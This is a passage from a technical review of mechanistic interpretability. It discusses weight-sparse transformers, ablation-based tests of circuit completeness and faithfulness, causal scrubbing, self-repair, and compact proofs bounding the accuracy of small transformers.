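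A test on larger models supports that expectation. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to decompose one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four of which activated the same subcomponent. For Gemma 2 2B, it was right 20% of the time with VPD's subcomponents, the rate for guessing, and 62% of the time with those from Cao and colleagues' own method. Their method ties each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations and trains it to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, so training does not depend on signals from the model's distant final output. The method scales better than VPD and produces clearer parts, but it omits the any-combination rule, VPD's safeguard against cancelling contributions, because they found that the rule had mixed or negative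 effects.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can train a network that has fewer connections to explain, instead of analyzing an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

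The researchers compared circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target, replacing the removed parts with their average activations. The remaining circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When they removed only the circuit, performance fell severely, so the rest of the model could not do the task in its place.

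One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation leaves out the other 32. Only some of the circuit's components have the same meaning throughout the training text.

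The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets to close, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list dilutes this average, so the model should fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The full model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers tested the prediction on inputs unlike those they used to find the circuit.

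For a sparse model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also reported preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using learned maps between their activations. Any mismatch between the two models would be a new unexplained residual.

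Twenty tasks cover only a small part of what such a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from across the MLP layers. They set each weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

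About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories. The rates were 1.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. These rates are probably underestimates, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. However, a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does. Drori, who trained the two story models, has also warned that circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable yet unfaithful.

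Sparse training shortens the tail but does not eliminate it. The sparse models had many more weights whose removal noticeably changed the loss, and about a quarter of those weights had a reliable rule. But in all four models, the effects of individual weights ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001. The weights with the smallest effects were the hardest to explain, either because their influence is too small to measure or because a short rule about nearby tokens cannot express what they do.

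## Testing completeness by ablation and sampling

Whichever units researchers choose, they need to check that their list of the parts they believe carry out a task is complete. Most do this by ablating parts of the network on a sample of inputs and comparing the results with their explanation's predictions.

### Three formal tests

Wang and colleagues defined quantitative measures of faithfulness, completeness and minimality for GPT-2 small's name task. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K any set of heads within the circuit. M \ K is the model with the heads in K ablated. F is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence, averaged over examples. F(C) is this average when every head outside the circuit is set to its average activation.

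- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every K.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be some K for which ablating v as well as K changes the lead substantially.

The completeness test exposes duplicates, such as the backup heads, that an explanation can omit and still be faithful. The minimality test also removes a set of components K, because removing one of two duplicates changes nothing while the other remains.

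The full model's average lead was 3.56 and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct name differed by only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete. All 26 heads passed the minimality test by changing the lead by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K, which is a low bar.

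Completeness is much harder to test, because 26 heads have 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million. An exhaustive search might be possible for one small model, but each extra component doubles the number of subsets. A circuit of 200 neurons, like the one Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, has about 10^60.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a few subsets of three kinds: ten chosen at random, each class of heads with a shared function, and ten built by a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to maximise the discrepancy. The random subsets and the classes produced only small discrepancies, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. Most of the greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no recognisable meaning, so a researcher would have been unlikely to think of them.

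Random choice also covers subset sizes unevenly. A random subset of the 26 heads usually contains about 13, and only about 0.12% of subsets contain five or fewer. Ten random subsets would almost certainly not test what happens when only a few heads fail.

The completeness score that Arora and colleagues use requires only one ablation of the whole circuit, which takes little compute but can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose some backup heads outside the circuit depend on a signal from early heads inside it. Ablating the whole circuit also disables the backups, so the model fails as it would if the circuit were complete. Ablating only the circuit's later heads would leave the backups working and show that the circuit is missing them.

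### Causal scrubbing

Ablating a component can show that a network uses it, but not what it computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety organisation, introduced a way to test claims about both. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a diagram of simple calculations and match each calculation to a part of the network. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C and the third number do not matter. The test then has five steps:

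1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Starting from the output and working backwards, pick a new random input for each part in the hypothesis. It must give the same result as the reference input for that part's calculation. For part A, (8, 0, 4) is acceptable, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. For parts that do not matter under the hypothesis, use activations from any random input.
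4. Repeat this for the parts that feed into each part, back to the start of the network.
5. Run the network with all these substitutions, and average its loss over many such runs.

If the hypothesis is right, the substitutions preserve everything the network uses, and the loss should not change. The usual score is

performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the substitutions, and L_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. Redwood Research uses activations from real inputs instead of zeros or averages because they keep each component within its normal range and preserve its variation.

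The organisation applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The proposed explanation attributes the answer to three attention heads. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The second test case was induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. In the standard account, a first-layer head records which token came before each position, and a second-layer head uses this record to find and copy B.

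| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Brackets: the three heads, plus how two of them check the counts and the first bracket | 88% |
| Brackets: the three heads, plus how the other checks nesting | 84% |
| Brackets: all of these claims together | 72% |
| Induction: the standard account | 35% |
| Induction: a revised account | 86% |

The bracket score fell as the explanation became more specific, because each added claim permits more substitutions and so more ways for the hypothesis to fail. The complete version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. For induction, the standard account described a real mechanism but left out most of what the model was using. The researchers improved the score by letting the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing more information from the first layer to reach the second, and treating three first-layer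 heads separately.

A score of 86% is harder to interpret, because the missing 14% might come from many small omissions or from one serious mistake. One of the developers later said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The scores are more useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model than for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

Causal scrubbing has trouble testing rare rules because each substitution needs another input with the same relevant property. Redwood Research gives the example of a text where one first name occurs at three specified positions and one surname at three others. There is probably only one such text in the dataset, so the method has nothing to substitute. It also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

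### Errors that cancel in an average

A false hypothesis can get a perfect score. Suppose a network should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last entry, a researcher replaces that entry's contribution with the one from another random list. Half the time the two entries are equal, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time 1 replaces −1 and it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

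This can happen only if the network makes errors that the substitutions can reduce, and every language model makes such errors. Comparing the errors on each list, instead of their average, would show that the hypothesis is false.

Redwood Research describes how this problem can arise with heuristics. If a model uses a fallible rule, other components may suppress it where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only hurt performance. An explanation that omits them therefore overstates the rule's contribution on those inputs, which can hide the omission of other components that help.

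*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the name circuit's scores varied widely across prompts, even though their average was good. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can hide such differences. If the model's lead is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other, both average 4, although the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. The extreme scores could come from prompts where the model's lead is close to zero. If the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%.

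The order of the arithmetic also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads and then divided one average by the other. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher score. They recommend that researchers also report the worst case.

### The choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the same circuit with different kinds of ablation. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with their average activations, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions, and some combinations produced scores below zero. If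 Wang and colleagues had started with a different ablation method, they might have had much less confidence in their circuit or found a different one.

These differences arise because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled directly from a program, so the correct explanation is known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every prompt. If researchers replace its activation with one from another prompt, nothing changes and the connection appears unnecessary. If they set it to zero, the model loses the positions and fails.

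Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this model because earlier researchers judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods substituted activations from other prompts. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit for that kind of ablation. A claim that a circuit is complete therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of ablation used.

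Test results also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 for variants of the name task. The circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, −0.41 on prompts with filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people. The circuit found on prompts with filler did better on the ordinary prompts, scoring 0.33. Since both circuits scored low even on the ordinary prompts, these results are better evidence that the method is unreliable than that GPT-2 uses a different mechanism for each variant.

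### Components that take over

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found attention layers compensating for one another even in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for individual heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). For many heads in the later layers of several models, ablating the head changed the logit by less than the head had directly contributed, which showed that the rest of the model made up for only part of the loss.

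Under self-repair, a head and its backup each look unimportant when researchers ablate them one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated in an otherwise intact model. In that case, no score based on these measurements can distinguish them.

Their solution is to ablate a known set of heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. They tested this on the three Name Mover Heads and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also tested how well a circuit without the backups predicted the effect of losing the Name Mover Heads. Its error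 was 0.47 logits, and adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24.

A small error on this test does not guarantee that researchers have found the right heads. A cruder ranking, by how much each head mattered after the first ablation, reduced the error further, to 0.18, but ablating the heads it selected had quite different effects from ablating the known backups. The method also requires researchers to know which set to remove first, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads can form 487,344 sets of three. The evidence is weaker outside the known backups. Across four kinds of mechanism, Gong and colleagues' ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of repair.

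"Dormant" may also be the wrong description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether factual statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers adjusted the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral value (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They found that the contribution of a later component r to the correct answer approximately follows a straight line:

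E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If γ_r is negative, the component pushes harder against the answer as the signal strengthens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Ablating the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like repair even though nothing has switched on. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the correct answer's lead by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive γ. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

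This account also helps explain why scores vary with the kind of ablation. Replacing activations with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts gives λ different values, which also vary from prompt to prompt. If the account holds generally, researchers could look for backups in the intact model, among the components that already push against the answer. They would then have to explain many of the cancelling contributions that a net count leaves out. But the main evidence comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

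### Several explanations that all pass

Even a circuit with a perfect score may not be the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

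They also tested two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that either is true. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They then changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether their outputs still matched. They found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

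Completeness tests could settle part of this. If several separate circuits can each perform the task, ablating one will reveal another, and a complete explanation should list them all. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by connections that do nothing useful. But ablation cannot decide between the two algorithms, since both have passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to help people predict or control a network. XOR may also be unusually ambiguous, because with only four input combinations it places few constraints on an explanation.

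There is some evidence that larger networks have more in common than their circuits suggest. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for directions in which a layer's activations vary and which strongly affect the output, and kept the leading few as the network's "core". Schiffman then tested whether the network could do the task with only the core at that layer, and whether it failed when the core was removed.

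Three transformers that learned the same four-state random process from different random starting points had almost unrelated weights. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores lay in nearly perpendicular directions, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99 after the best linear matching. In six language models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled whether the model used singular or plural verbs, and reversing that direction switched one to the other. The six models also had compact cores for the name task.

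The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found remains despite these findings, because two networks can represent the same quantities but calculate them with different rules, and a shared core describes only the quantities. The tasks also explain some of the similarity. The probabilities of four states must add up to 1, which leaves three independent numbers to represent, and a choice between singular and plural needs only one. Keeping only the leading directions also excludes most of any long tail.

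One of Schiffman's experiments suggests how training can create a tail. Schiffman continued training transformers that had learned modular addition, with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but the number that had to be removed before the network failed rose sharply. Spreading a calculation over many equivalent mechanisms reduces the penalty. If one mechanism contributes 1, its penalty is proportional to 1² = 1. If 26 mechanisms contribute 1/26 each, the total is 26 × (1/26)², or 1/26. When Schiffman turned the penalty off after the networks had learned the task, their cores stayed compact.

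### The search for a minimal circuit

Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour is computationally hard in general, even for a simple network of heuristics. Suppose each neuron is active only on some of the inputs whose correct answer is "yes", and the network outputs "yes" if at least one neuron is active. The smallest sufficient circuit is then the smallest group of neurons that together cover all those inputs. Finding this group is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. A greedy search can return a group several times larger than necessary. Unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm will in some cases return a group that exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

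Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and Méloux and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that listing every possible circuit in a complex model is intractable. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier to analyze, but published circuits are often larger than they need to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from each of two published circuits had little effect. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

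Checking whether any single component can be removed from a circuit is much easier than finding the smallest circuit, because it takes only one test per component. But a circuit that passes, meaning no single component can be removed, may still be far larger than necessary. If one neuron recognises every relevant input and ten others each recognise a different tenth, the group of ten passes the check, although the one neuron would be enough.

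### What a sample can certify

Suppose researchers define a failure precisely, for example as a prompt on which the circuit and the model prefer different names. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N tests without a failure, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. A hundred tests without a failure give a limit of about 3%. A limit of one in a million takes 3 million tests, and there could still be a thousand failures a day if the model answers a billion prompts daily.

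The same calculation applies to samples of ablations. Ten random subsets without a failure give an exact upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, so the ten that Wang and colleagues tried could not rule out large discrepancies on about 17 million of the circuit's 67 million subsets. The rule also works only if each test is scored as a pass or fail. An average score gives no such limit, because a high average can include any number of small failures or a few large ones.

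The limit applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, so even 100,000 prompts reveal little about sentences with a different structure. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as one about Mary having a good day, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Some of the circuit's heads also attended to the repeated name, a pattern that was absent from the original prompts and not covered by the explanation.

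## Proofs that bound the unexplained part

Tests on a sample can bound how often an explanation fails, but only for inputs like those in the sample. A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input in the set. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how small transformers work to write much shorter proofs.

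### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy over these inputs is at least b". Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates b from the network's weights, and the argument shows that b can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

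The explanation guides the design of the program, such as which inputs to treat together and which parts of the network to replace with a simple limit. Because the argument holds for all possible weights, a wrong explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee, only to a low one. (The researchers left the difference between a computer's rounded arithmetic and exact arithmetic to future work.)

To measure understanding, b and the length of the proof must be considered together. Someone who knows nothing about a network can prove that its accuracy is at least zero without any calculation, or find its exact accuracy by running it on every input. Getting a high b from a short calculation requires knowing something about the network that makes most of the checking unnecessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly lists compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity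 of an explanation.

The program also has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this with pessimal ablation, which gives the unexplained parts whichever values do the most damage, instead of zeros or averages. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 3 logits. If the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 2, the network must be right. If the best available limit is 4, the program counts the input as an error, even though the network may answer it correctly. A guarantee of 70% accuracy is therefore a minimum, and the network may also be right on some of the other 30%. When researchers know only the sizes of small contributions, as with the 3,000 components in the first section, they have to assume that all of them reduce the right answer's lead.

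### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Copying a number raises its logit more than any other. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

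The last number in the sequence also affects the output without passing through the head, and the order of the numbers affects both attention and copying. These effects are small. When the researchers removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy only changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives average results for some of them, with the operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

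| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention, with errors bounded factor by factor | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
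| The same, with a simplified direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified direct path, with errors bounded by singular values alone | 0.000003 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, so its guarantee is the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on mixtures of them. To cover (10, 25, 50, 30), for example, they check sequences that keep 50 as the maximum and 30 as the last number and contain at most one other value, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (25, 25, 50, 30). They also assume the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and the calculation takes about 4 million times fewer operations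 than brute force. These worst-case assumptions lower the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

The reduction in computation is much greater for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which the researchers estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

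The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Since the head gives little attention to numbers far below the maximum, their exact values hardly matter. The researchers choose a minimum gap, often between 1 and 5, and treat every number at least that far below the maximum as if it were the most harmful of them. Sequences with a smaller number inside the gap are counted as errors, which made up 6.9% of sequences in the network they examined most closely. The proof loses further accuracy because the program calculates the effects of different parts of the network separately and then combines the worst cases.

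The remaining proofs replace the attention scores, the direct path or both with simple approximations and bound the resulting error. For a network of this size, they save almost no operations, partly because nobody found a way to bound the copying step with little computation, so every proof still calculates it in full. The approximations would matter more in networks with a larger range of numbers.

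### The "mean+diff" trick

Combining separate worst cases can give a very loose bound. Suppose a network's margin for the right answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable has 64 possible values. Checking every combination takes 262,144 evaluations of the sum. Minimizing f and g separately takes only 8,192 evaluations, but the two minima may require different values of y, so their sum may be lower than the true minimum margin.

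Suppose, for example, that y is either 1 or 2. Regardless of x, f is 5 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. The value of g is about −4 when y = 1 and about 1 when y = 2, and z changes it by at most 0.1. The minimum of f is 0 and the minimum of g is −4.1, so adding them gives a lower bound of −4.1 on the sum. The proof fails because this bound combines the value of f at y = 2 with the value of g at y = 1, which can't occur together.

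Moving the average of g over z into f solves this. The new f is 5 − 4 = 1 when y = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1 when y = 2, so its minimum is 1. The rest of g is never below −0.1, so the limit is now 0.9, which is the true minimum. The calculation still considers only two variables at a time.

In the real networks, this trick raised the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702. The explanation of the network was the same in both cases, so a guarantee depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. But the trick also requires some knowledge of the network, because it helps only if the part that remains after averaging varies little.

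### Counting what the explanation leaves open

Gross and colleagues also measured how much of each network a proof leaves unexplained. Their measure, unexplained dimensionality, is the number of values that a proof must calculate because the explanation does not predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that produces 64 logits for each of 16.8 million sequences, which is 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only five tables, which describe the direct path and the effects of numbers and positions on attention and copying. The tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴.

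Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter. However, the number of unexplained dimensions does not measure whether the explanation is accurate. Two proofs in the table each leave about 2¹² dimensions unexplained, but one guarantees 0.675 and the other 0.316.

Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but gave weaker guarantees. They relied on a more compressed description of the network, which loses some accuracy unless the network fits it exactly. Among networks compared using the same type of proof, those that matched the explanation more closely got better guarantees. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore requires proofs of roughly equal length.

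### Small errors that might add up

The most important negative result concerns the attention scores. For each possible last number, the network has a score for every number it could attend to, and these scores form a 64 × 64 matrix. The matrix is almost rank one, meaning that nearly all of it is a single pattern, in which the score rises with the number attended to and hardly depends on the last number. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. The largest singular value is about 7,800 on average and the next is about 13, so the leading pattern accounts for more than 99.99% of the matrix's squared size. By the usual standards of interpretability, this pattern explains the matrix almost completely.

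A proof still needs a bound on the remainder. The researchers could find one by calculating the whole matrix, but the shorter proof is meant to avoid that calculation. The matrix is the product of four smaller ones, so they split each smaller matrix into its strongest patterns and a remainder that looks like noise. They calculated every product that includes any of the strong patterns, which left only the product of the four remainders to bound.

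In the network the researchers examined most closely, this product changes the difference between any two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. The main pattern raises the score by about 7 for each step up in the number (the earlier figure of 1.24 is measured after the network divides scores by the square root of 32), so the true error is at most about a quarter of a step. The limits they could prove were much larger.

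| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the product and inspect it | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Calculate the product and use its largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

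With a limit of 97, the head is guaranteed to attend more to the larger of two numbers only if they differ by about 14 or more. The largest number exceeds every smaller one by that much in only about 40% of sequences, and the proof that uses this limit guarantees an average accuracy of 0.316. With a limit of 2,732, the numbers would have to differ by 390, which is impossible because they range from 0 to 63, so the proof gives no useful guarantee.

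These limits are so loose because they allow for the worst possible alignment between the four factors, in which each remainder has its largest output in the direction that the next one amplifies most. The directions in the real network don't line up this way. Two random directions in 32 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.18, whereas the worst case assumes an overlap of 1. But Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that rules out the worst case for these particular weights. They call this problem compounding structureless noise and speculate that, in many networks, there is no short explanation for why such errors don't add up.

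Better techniques can recover some of the loss. For example, multiplying some of the factors together before bounding the error reduced the limit to 5.67. But this result comes from a single attention head, and a larger network has many more places where small errors could compound.

The researchers also replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of similar size. The largest difference was then about 1.31, fairly close to the true 1.85 and far below all the proven limits. Treating the remainders as noise therefore gives a good rough estimate. They are not pure noise, however, because the true value was about four standard deviations above the random average. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which the next section covers.

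### Proofs for modular addition and group operations

Most of the heuristics in earlier sections were found in MLPs, which the networks that find the largest number don't have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with a 512-neuron MLP that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Such networks place each number on several circles, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways of combining the positions. The "clock" method is the rotation described in the first section. In the "pizza" method, the network averages the two positions. The average of two points at angles ka and kb lies along the line at angle k(a + b)/2, so the MLP has to double that angle to get the sum.

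Earlier researchers had confirmed that the MLP does this by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues explained how. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the total for one circle would be

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ.

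This explanation makes it possible to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on any inputs. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and only the |x| term is nonlinear. For that term, the slope of the curve is at most 2 in absolute value, so the height of a rectangle is wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's φ. Adding up these errors gives a limit that depends only on the positions and widths of the rectangles, so it holds for every a, b and c.

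For the four circles in their main network, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. One reason for the gap is that the rectangles overlap in some places and leave spaces in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. The researchers did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, the same difficulty Gross and colleagues had with attention scores. The bounds hold for all inputs, but they limit the error in only one part of the MLP's output and do not guarantee that the network's answers are correct.

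The study also found a small component that matters on particular inputs. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of a circle, their average is close to the centre and the pizza method produces only a weak signal. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this weaker response favours the correct answer in exactly those cases. An explanation that omitted this response would be accurate for most inputs but wrong about how the network handles these.

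Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy guarantees for another task. Their main networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs of inputs. Researchers had already proposed two different algorithms for these networks. One of them, from *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), is based on subsets called cosets. That paper also cautions that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

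Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to construct an idealised version of each network. The idealised network is symmetrical, so the correct answer's margin over the other answers is the same for all 14,400 pairs, and one calculation covers them all. The proof bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones on each pair. The real network must be correct on every pair where that difference is too small to overcome the margin.

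This proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. Compact proofs can therefore reveal that an explanation is incomplete even when it has experimental support. They are less informative when they fail, because the other 55% of networks might use a different mechanism or the same one with deviations that the proof cannot bound tightly enough.

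### Circuits with provable guarantees

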